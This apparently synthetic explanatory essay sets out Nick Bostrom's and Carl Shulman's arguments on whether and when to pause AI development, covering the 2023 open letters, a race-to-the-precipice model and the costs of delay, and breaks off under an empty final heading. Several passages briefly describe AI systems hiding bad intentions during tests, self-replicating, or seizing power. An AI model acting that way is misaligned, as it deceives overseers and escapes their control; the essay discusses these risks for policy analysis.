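# Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman on when to pause AI

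## What is an AI pause, and what was proposed in 2023?

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability. In a slowdown, by contrast, developers continue at a reduced pace. Both ideas reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Much of the argument since then has been about whether to pause immediately or save the pause for when AI is much more powerful.

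Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, was the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to April 2024. Carl Shulman, a research associate there in 2016, wrote several papers with him. They seem never to have issued a joint statement on pausing AI. In 2023 Bostrom warned that fear of AI might lead to a permanent ban, and Shulman argued that governments should slow AI down when it nears the ability to automate AI research. Others have since combined these views into one position, that any pause should be coordinated, come late in AI's development, and be brief rather than permanent.

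### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because improving AI is itself cognitive work. Once AI does most of that work, each improvement helps produce the next. This could lead to very fast progress, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

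Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A failure of alignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligence it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. Bostrom can count a permanent ban on superintelligence as a possible catastrophe under this definition, because people could survive indefinitely in a world far worse than the one they might have had.

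How bad a delay is depends on whose interests count, so people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether to delay it. Suppose that waiting ten years makes a good outcome slightly more likely. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, the wait is a serious loss, because many people who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence will die during it. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today, so slightly improving their chance of a good outcome matters far more than losing ten years.

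### The two letters of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months the training ...". The institute dated the letter 22 March and released it about a week later. Few companies could hope to train such a system. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market would have continued.

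The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter did not define "more powerful." *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also conceded that the wider work of regulation would take longer than six months.

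Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, explained the choice of six months on *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the number was added and removed in successive drafts. It was kept in the belief that a six-month pause would give people confidence that the labs could pause at all. A failed request would also be informative. Labs that ignored a request to stop indefinitely could say they would have agreed to six months, and Tallinn wanted to rule out that reply. He had also noticed that people at the labs often spoke of the need to be careful and to coordinate, but never said when.

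Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders initially signed the letter, and the institute's count later reached 31,810. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among the signatories. None of the leading labs announced a pause.

Two months later, on 30 May, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." This time the heads of the leading labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, along with more than 350 others. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Meta's leaders did not sign,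 as the center acknowledged in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Many people signed only the extinction statement, mainly because it committed them to no policy. The center wanted to show how many experts took the worst risks seriously, which it could do without proposing a remedy, so people who disagreed sharply about the remedy could all sign. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Hinton thought a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported, though he also said he considered AI an existential risk, and a fairly close one. He had another reason not to sign the pause letter in March, because he avoided criticizing any company while he worked at Google. Shulman told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that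 he supported the statement and not the letter, because he expects a pause to do far more good later, when AI can speed up its own development.

The heads of the labs may have had a simpler motive, since a pause would have set their companies back in a way that signing the statement did not. Their signatures are therefore decent evidence that they took the risk seriously, or at least wanted the public to think so, but very weak evidence about what measures they would have accepted.

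### Kinds of pause

The letter described one of many possible pauses, and people who say they are for or against "a pause" often mean quite different designs. Four questions are enough to tell most of these designs apart.

Pause proposals differ in how long the pause would last. The letter asked for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine the same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions. An indefinite pause has no end date, but it could still end, whereas a permanent halt would mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over Bostrom's worry is about how likely an indefinite pause is to become a permanent halt. Other proposals set conditions for ending the pause instead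 of a date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered over 134,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. The statement does not specify how to judge whether either condition has been met.

A pause can be voluntary or binding, and the letter proposed both. It called first for labs to pause voluntarily, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. The institute's staff cited as a precedent the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them. A voluntary pause holds only those who choose to join, which is a bigger weakness when those who stay out stand to make a fortune.

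A binding pause applies only to the countries it covers. A U.S. law would stop American labs but not Chinese ones, whereas a treaty among all the great powers would stop both. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he might take a different view of a pause if it were a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. The Future of Life Institute's staff thought the issue mattered less for their own proposal because six months is too short for anyone to catch up, though that argument gets weaker as the pause gets longer.

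The letter called for a pause to begin "immediately". Under a conditional pause, the parties agree on the terms in advance and stop only when a stated capability or danger sign appears. For example, developers might promise to halt once a model can copy itself onto new servers and keep itself running without human help, and to resume only after showing that they have the danger under control. Such a rule needs tests, and Tallinn mentioned in 2023 that Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center was already working on evaluations of what models could do in principle. A conditional pause should be easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything on the day of signing. The hard part is choosing a trigger that takes effect before the danger arrives and that a company can't easily dispute.

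### Why competitors cut corners

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's staff guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already built a small mathematical model of that pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The larger *µ* is, the more capability matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is small, a careless team can easily beat a more capable one.

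Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Let one team trim its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it, so it gains *εse/µ*. But it had a *1/n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at a cost of *ε/n*. Gain and cost balance when *s = µ/(en)*, which leaves a chance of disaster of *1 − µ/(en)*. (If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete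 safety.)

The number of teams does its damage through the cost term. In a crowded field each team is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose from being reckless if it does, and it cuts further. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases in which teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
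|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

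The authors found the effect of knowledge surprising. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When every team knows every other team's capability, the runner-up could drop precautions to overtake the leader. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up. This safety level equals the size of the lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% chance of disaster. The ranking of the other two cases can change. Where enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

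This very simple model has no timeline, so it cannot show when a pause would help most, and its teams never learn anything about safety as their systems improve. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything. But it does show how a team that would prefer to be careful can end up taking large risks, without anyone being foolish or malicious. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams, and making agreements that let everybody move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. A joint pause would be one such agreement.

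The result about knowledge still poses a problem for a pause. Each side will want to verify that the others have stopped, and inspections may reveal how close the rivals are. If the agreement then collapses, the teams will resume racing with the knowledge that makes a narrow leader reckless. Secrecy isn't an easy solution because, as the authors point out, it can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

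## Why does Bostrom think never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe?

Even if rivals managed to pause AI development together, they would still have to restart it. Bostrom worried in 2023 that fear of AI might grow until nobody could restart it, and that the world would then never build superintelligence.

In November of that year, Bostrom said in an interview with Florence Read for the British website UnHerd that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence," because he believes that no really great future is reachable without it. Over the previous year he had started "slightly worrying" that attention to the risks might overshoot and AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it. The result might be a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops it, something close to a permanent ban, which he thought "could be very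 bad". He still considered this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He also still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were.

The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented all this as an about-face. It quoted an unnamed "recent podcast interview" in which Bostrom spoke of a "big wrecking ball" and a "social stampede". This was the UnHerd interview, although UnHerd's edited transcript omits the wrecking ball. Both phrases appear in the longer transcript that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz printed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023). In that transcript, Read also asks Bostrom whether he regrets his focus on risk, and he answers "Yeah". He explains that for decades perhaps five people worked on controlling AI while ten thousand built it, and that there is less need to add to the concern now that others recognize the problem. This explains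 why he would move on to other work, but gives little reason to regret the earlier warnings.

Bostrom's main point was not new. He had told IBTimes UK in 2015 that it would be "a great tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, and he said much the same in the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). In 2023 he changed his view of how likely that outcome was. In *AI Utopia* (2024), he and the podcaster Sam Harris discussed the "twin concerns" of failed alignment and failure to make progress, and in a 2025 interview with Adam Ford he used the stronger phrase "existential catastrophe". Even that phrase fits the definition of existential risk he had used in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on the losses from delaying technology.

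### The argument

Bostrom's first premise is that the best futures need superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not at least help solve. With advanced nanotechnology, it could end disease and poverty, and it could stop aging or let people move their minds onto computers. Bostrom doubts that human scientists have enough time to do most of this by themselves, since he thinks civilization is unlikely to stay on track for even a thousand years.

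The premise also involves a value judgment. Someone who would be content with a somewhat richer and healthier version of today's world has less to lose from a permanent halt. But many of those most afraid of AI accept the premise. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders would regard never building AGI as "the worst catastrophe in history". Those leaders include Yudkowsky, who has nonetheless called for an indefinite moratorium. He and Bostrom disagree much more about what is likely to happen than about whether a permanent halt would be bad.

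The other two premises are that some other technology may kill us first, and that an aligned superintelligence would protect us from it. Bostrom's main examples are synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, including weapons. If both premises are true, the order in which technologies arrive matters. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the way to minimize the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Twenty years later he told Read that he would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology, though he added that people need some time to prepare for it.

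### AI first or AI last

Bostrom gave no numbers for this argument, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, and superintelligence carries 10%. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81.2%, so the total risk is about 18.8%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it deals with the other two dangers, so the total risk is 10%.

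People who wait can use the time to make AI safer. If *a* is the risk from AI built early and *r* is the risk from AI built later, waiting is safer overall when 0.9025 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *a*, where 0.9025 is the chance of surviving the other two technologies. With *a* at 10%, waiting is safer only if it cuts the risk from AI below about 0.3%, which would be hard for any safety research to achieve. But with *a* at 30%, waiting is safer if it cuts that risk below about 22%. So somebody who thinks early AI would be very dangerous can accept Bostrom's reasoning and still want to wait.

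These sums also assume a very long wait, during which both of the other technologies arrive and do their worst. A brief pause runs much less of that risk. If the combined 9.75% falls evenly over a century, ten years of it come to only about 1%, and waiting becomes much easier to justify:

| Risk from AI built early | Waiting for both other technologies wins if AI risk falls below | Waiting ten years wins if AI risk falls below |
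|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never wins | 4.0% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 22.4% | 29.3% |

The ordering argument is therefore a strong objection to waiting a century, but a weak one to waiting a few years unless one of the other dangers is close.

The argument also can't show by itself that a permanent halt would be a catastrophe. With the same numbers, never building superintelligence leaves a 9.75% risk from the other two technologies, slightly less than the 10% risk from building it first. In 2003 Bostrom was comparing building it early with building it late, because he assumed that someone would probably build superintelligence eventually if it was feasible. To conclude that a permanent halt would be a catastrophe, he needs his first premise, that even the survivors would miss most of what the future could have held.

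The premise that AI reduces other risks is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz thinks that current AI makes them worse, and expects this to continue until roughly the arrival of AGI. He expects to worry more about nuclear war than about synthetic biology or nanotechnology for decades, unless AI speeds those two up. If he is right, part of each 5% is a risk from AI, and slowing AI down would reduce it. One of his readers objected that there are other defenses, such as settlements beyond Earth, which would keep a pandemic from killing everyone. On this view, only the protection that superintelligence adds to those defenses should count in its favor. That is fair, but the settlements would have to be established before the pandemic began.

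### A long delay and a permanent halt

On the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, never building superintelligence would be enormously worse than building it much later, and *Astronomical Waste* explains why.

Bostrom first estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization might get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If simulated people count, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even if only biological people count, and each star can support ten billion of them, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

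Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of years or decades would waste a tiny fraction of that time, while an existential catastrophe would waste all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom, who assumes billions of years, puts the figure at over 10 million.

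This is an exchange rate, not a proposal to wait that long, and a real delay brings dangers of its own. The calculation also assumes that lives add up in value however many there are, and that a good life counts for about as much whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks the conclusion would hold even if both assumptions were loosened somewhat. The calculation further assumes that people who had waited for a million years would still want to build a civilization that we would recognize as good, which seems shakier to me than the other two assumptions.

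On a strict reading of the impersonal view, a permanent halt is almost as bad as extinction because the delay never ends, so almost any gamble on AI would be better. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks never building AGI would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. He would accept a risk of extinction above 2% but far below 50% to avoid a permanent halt. In expected-value terms, he must think that a world without superintelligence keeps well over half the value of a good future with it. Bostrom calls never building superintelligence an "existential catastrophe", which implies that such a world keeps much less.

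On the strict view, the length of a pause hardly matters compared with the chance that it never ends. If a pause would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, it is worth having only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 5%. Above that level, the pause adds more risk of losing the future than it removes.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more on the person-affecting view, and he returned to the trade-off between speed and safety in a 2026 paper on timing.

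### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Bostrom told Read that new tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship might lock in whatever orthodoxy prevails five or ten years from now, including an orthodoxy against AI. According to the longer transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he also thought that if attitudes kept changing for a few more years as fast as they had in the previous year, the world would pretty much have a permanent ban. But one unusual year is weak evidence for such a trend.

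Some past moratoriums were temporary. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 but soon resumed them. In 2014, the U.S. government paused funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous, and later lifted the pause. Others lasted or led to longer-term restrictions. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958, and although the Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961, a treaty banned tests above ground two years later. Many countries still forbid human cloning and the editing of heritable genes in embryos. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Regulation can also restrain a technology without an explicit ban. American law allows companies to build nuclear plants, but regulation has helped to keep the country's nuclear capacity roughly flat since 1990.

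A pause on AI shares features with both groups. As with recombinant DNA, many capable people would badly want to resume and could make a lot of money by doing so. But the biologists could agree on precautions for particular experiments, whereas an advanced AI system might hide its intentions during tests. If regulators demanded proof of safety, they might wait for decades. Meanwhile chips would improve, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump, which would strengthen the case for extending the pause again. People might also support an extension because they fear for their jobs.

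Maintaining the pause would be hard, though, because any country that broke it might become immensely rich. The price of computation has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. If that continues, even a policy that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within seven to ten years, or sooner with better algorithms. Governments would probably need to monitor research and computing all over the world to maintain a pause for generations. The difficulty makes a permanent halt less likely, but it also means that any halt that lasts will probably be enforced by a very powerful state.

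Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI isn't too difficult technically and civilization doesn't destroy itself in the next few decades. The chance must be higher if a pause happens, since a permanent halt is much less likely without one. So on the strict impersonal view, a real pause might fail to meet the 5% threshold in the example above. Mowshowitz doubts that societies lock themselves in for so long, and thinks philosophers such as Bostrom overrate the danger. Bensinger accepts that overreaction is possible but considers underreaction far more likely and far more harmful. The realistic futures he imagines in which humanity survives usually include some excessive caution and a long, unnecessary delay.

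Mowshowitz and Rob Miles, whom he quotes, also doubt that governments can aim for the "right" amount of concern and stop there. Mowshowitz fears rules that take away useful everyday AI while the most dangerous training runs continue. Miles expects society to overreact and underreact at the same time, taking dramatic measures that achieve little while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. If so, calming the public could weaken useful precautions as well as harmful ones.

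A simpler objection to Bostrom's worry is that people can lift a ban. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that we have a thousand years to correct too much caution but no chance to correct too much recklessness. I find this convincing for a ban that rests on public opinion, because opinion on many subjects has changed enormously within the last century. The argument fails for a regime that uses AI to watch its citizens and suppress dissent. Another reader pointed out that such a regime could prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence without any visible disaster, and that this would fit Bostrom's idea of an existential catastrophe. A short pause on the largest training runs needs much less policing, because governments can inspect a few huge data centers without watching everyone who owns a computer.

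## Why does Shulman want to slow down late rather than early?

Carl Shulman accepts that AI development may have to slow down, but he wants most of the slowing to happen when AI is about to automate AI research. He set out his views in two long interviews, a year apart, that differ in emphasis.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman argued that governments should stretch the intelligence explosion over years instead of letting it happen in months. He wanted enough breathing room to slow down, "not necessarily right now, although that could be valuable", so he was not against slowing down early as such.

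Shulman made his explicit case against an early pause in a July 2024 interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). He was answering the narrower question of why he had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He thought that pause was "probably bad on the merits", and a poor use of political influence even if it did some good.

### Why later months are worth more

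Shulman's first reason is that progress could speed up sharply once AI does the research. He told Patel that in the history of computer hardware, each doubling of research labor went with four or five doublings of computing power. Suppose the figure is four, AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in step with computing power. Each doubling of computing power then takes about 19% more work than the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes about 59% as long. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes about seven months and the fifth about six weeks.

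A six-month delay gives people more time to understand what they have built, and it postpones half a doubling of progress during the first doubling but four doublings at the pace of the fifth. Real progress won't be this regular, because chip factories take years to build and good ideas may run short. But as Shulman told Patel, better software makes every existing chip more useful, so some of the acceleration could happen before new factories are built.

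The other reason is that people could do more with a late pause. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the big question about any pause is what happens during it. In 2023 he thought perhaps a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. Three hundred people do 150 person-years of work in six months. If AI systems could do the work of another 10,000 safety researchers, the total would be more than 5,000 person-years. Shulman imagined governments requiring developers to spend 50% or even 90% of their AI budgets on safety research.

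This plan relies on help from AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Shulman answers that people can check much more than they can invent. For example, researchers can train an AI to lie about something they already know, then test whether their lie detector still works. He would also rather split the research among many weaker models, each working separately on a small piece, than give it all to one very intelligent model. That would be slower, and he would spend some of the extra time on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* also favors waiting, because alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on.

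Some of the necessary work may be impossible to hurry, though. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warned in *We're Not Ready* that good enough information security could take years to build. Nobody can predict when breakthroughs in alignment will come, and he thought even decades might not be enough. If he is right, a few extra months at the end would come too late for much of this work. Other critics expect AI to speed up mathematics and programming, where it gets quick feedback, far more than philosophy or long-term strategy. Philosophy and strategy would then be badly behind when a late pause began. Shulman thinks alignment is closer to engineering than to pure theory, which would make it easier to automate.

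Shulman's own estimates give some support to starting earlier. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, because he hoped there would be decades more to prepare. Asked to explain the 75% chance of avoiding a takeover, he gave roughly equal credit to precautions taken beforehand and to closely supervised help from AI in the last few months. An early slowdown would leave more time for the precautions, so on his account it could help with about half of the problem.

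### Is a delay of one to three years worth it?

Shulman told Patel that if slowing down could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would be "just a clear win" to take one, two or three years over the intelligence explosion instead of a few months. He didn't estimate how many people would die during the delay, but this is easy to do from the death rate. According to *The costs of caution*, a 2023 essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 150,000 people die every day. In recent years the number has been closer to 170,000, or 62 million a year.

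If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, an assumption that strongly favors speed, a three-year delay would result in about 186 million deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 820 million expected deaths, more than four times as many, so Shulman's trade is a good one even on a person-affecting view.

The answer depends heavily on how much risk the delay removes:

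| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Longest delay worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 820 million | 13 years |
| 5 percentage points | 410 million | 6.6 years |
| 2 percentage points | 164 million | 2.6 years |
| 1 percentage point | 82 million | 1.3 years |

A three-year delay has to cut the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. A reduction that large seems plausible if the delay comes in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when capable AI can help make the next systems safe, but much less so if it comes when researchers have only weak models to study and competitors keep building chips. The calculation therefore supports a late delay only if Shulman is right about when extra time helps most.

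The sum also assumes that a takeover would kill everyone, although people might survive, and it counts every death equally. Some people accept waiting even though they have a personal stake in faster progress. *The costs of caution* favours slowing down, but its writer had grandparents in their nineties and thought fast AI progress might be their best chance of living more than a few more years.

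### Who gains from an early pause?

A voluntary pause mainly stops the people who are already worried. Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours that if only the companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement paused, the least concerned companies would gain on them. Likewise, the United States and its allies led the world in making advanced chips, and a pause on their side alone would shrink that lead. In his view, the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have made this worse, because it covered training large models but not building chip factories and server farms, so rivals could have used the time to catch up on both.

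Shulman cares how far ahead the leading developer is because a developer with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken, as in the race model he built with Armstrong and Bostrom. He would therefore most like an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. His second choice is a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety, rather than the two a close race would allow. He considers a very close race between companies the worst case.

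Six months may be too short for rivals to catch up, as the Future of Life Institute's staff argued, but a pause short enough to preserve most of the lead would probably not achieve much.

The objection largely disappears if everybody has to stop, and Shulman was more open to a binding agreement among all the great powers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says he later wrote to her to clarify that he had meant unilateral pauses would be bad. Her group campaigns for an international pause, so their views on this point are closer than people who quote the interview against her tend to assume. But he didn't say he would want a universal pause to start immediately.

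Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. His ideal was a global pause backed by regulation that would cover investment, new hardware for large training runs and important algorithms as well as the training runs themselves. This would close the gap Shulman saw in the letter. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and would stop again before going beyond that. But Karnofsky was less sure about a partial pause, the only kind that seemed at all likely at the time. So he and Shulman disagree more about the ideal pause than about the ones governments might have adopted in 2023.

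### Does an early pause use up political will?

Shulman also thinks people who pause early may be unwilling to pause again when it matters more. While interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin summarized a related argument from one of Shulman's written comments. According to that summary, some people are very worried about AI, and others think the worry is absurd. The worried people have limited influence, so they should ask for whatever adds the most safety for the least annoyance to everyone else. A moratorium infuriates people who want AI's benefits quickly, and an early one adds little safety.

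Shulman would put an early pause far down his list of requests to policymakers, below alignment research and giving governments the ability to stop companies from cutting corners. He was enthusiastic about President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers report on the training of powerful new models. The order barely slowed development and made a later pause easier. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

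He also expects political will to grow as AI becomes obviously powerful. This had already begun by 2023. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, hardly anyone in the AI risk community demanded immediate strict regulation before 2022, but such demands were common a year or so later. Shulman told Patel that clear proof of an AI planning to seize power would make each government want to stop and believe that the others wanted to as well, since all could see the same danger.

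Such proof may never arrive, because an AI with bad intentions would have reason to hide them. Shulman concedes this, which is why he wants experiments that would expose such behavior early. He also compares AI with climate change, where scientists took decades to reach a firm consensus and governments still did less than they should have. An intelligence explosion wouldn't leave decades to reach a consensus. Evidence frightening enough to produce a pause may also make people reluctant to end it, which is what Bostrom fears.

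Elmore rejects the idea of saving up political will and considers it absurd to think society gets only one chance. She argues that nobody can reliably time a request to politicians, and that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now. People come to support ideas they have heard many times. An alarming accident would help the cause mainly if the public already knew that a pause could prevent the next one.

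Some evidence supports her view. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that influence grows when people use it successfully, citing research on American presidents whose victories in Congress led to more victories and higher approval. But the comparison is loose, because a president who wins a vote looks effective, whereas a six-month pause that cost a lot of money and had no visible benefit might make its supporters look foolish. Even asking for a pause can backfire. Some people who were glad to see the 2023 letter came to regret it, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI.

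Much of this dispute comes from confusing a campaign for a pause with the pause itself. Governments were never likely to stop AI development in 2023, when few voters cared about it. They will probably consider it seriously only after AI becomes a major political issue, and by then AI may be close to the point at which Shulman would want to slow down. In that case, early campaigning is mostly preparation for a late pause. Shulman's argument is strongest against using scarce meetings with officials to demand an immediate stop, and quite weak against explaining to the public why a pause might be needed.

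### How would anyone recognize the moment?

Waiting for the right moment to pause helps only if people recognize it in time. The Planned Obsolescence post that called for slowing down at once also gave top priority to pausing when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". The idea is clear, but it makes a poor test because the developer would have to know what a model can do before training it.

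Automation of research is easier to observe, but measuring it by the share of tasks AI does is misleading. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. So a lab that moves from 50% to 90% could describe this as steady progress in automation while its research becomes five times as fast. The last few tasks to be automated add the most speed, but they look like minor details from outside.

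Real research has other bottlenecks, such as the time an experiment takes to run, so the speedup will be smaller. But the pattern is still a reason to act early in the process. By the time a tenfold speedup is obvious, what used to be five years of progress will happen while a government spends six months negotiating. Shulman wants to slow down when AI is approaching the ability to automate research, and people who wait for proof that it has done so will probably miss that point.

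### Pausing on a condition

A conditional pause agreement would meet Elmore's demand to start early and Shulman's wish to save the stop itself for later. Governments could settle now what would trigger the pause, who would check, and which activities must stop. People who think dangerous AI is decades away could sign it and expect to give up little.

In 2023, Shulman told Patel about a similar arrangement. The United States and allied countries would share rules that barred companies from exceeding the size of earlier training runs by more than a set amount until they had passed a government safety inspection. Inspectors can measure the computing power used in a run, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can let a smaller run produce a more capable model than an earlier, larger one. A trigger based on the speed of research would be closer to what worries Shulman,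 but companies could dispute it more easily, and they would hold most of the data.

Shulman also warned that when people think the risk has fallen to 1% or 0.1%, they round it to zero and go ahead. If one country does this sooner than the others, their agreement to slow down may collapse while the danger is still real. He thinks time helps, because countries that repeatedly see each other keep the rules have better reasons to continue than countries making a single bargain.

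Employees of the leading labs have asked for this kind of preparation in an open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success partly to its wording. The letter calls for the ability to pace AI development, avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown", and separates laying the groundwork from intervening now, so people could sign it even if they thought it was too early to intervene. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the labs want the option of slowing down, but they don't show how many would use it today.

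In 2023 Shulman described the time to slow down as one when AI approaches the ability to automate research and progress would otherwise be "absurdly fast". That time is at least getting closer. By December 2026 AI is doing a growing share of the leading labs' research, so the first part of his description fits much better than it did in 2023. Whether the second part fits depends on how much AI is speeding up research and how quickly that speedup is growing.

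Under Shulman's argument, governments can act before they settle this. An international agreement takes a long time to negotiate and verify, so if the time to pause may be a year or two away, they should already be working out the terms. They also need regular figures from the labs on how much AI is accelerating research. Without those figures, a government could not tell a good time to pause from one that was already too late.

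## How long should a late pause last?

Shulman spoke of taking one to three years over the intelligence explosion, but he didn't work out an ideal length. Bostrom tried to calculate one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His working paper considers only the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, and leaves the impersonal view for future work. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

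Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. The problem is to find when the extra safety from waiting is no longer worth the deaths in the meantime.

### Launching now or never

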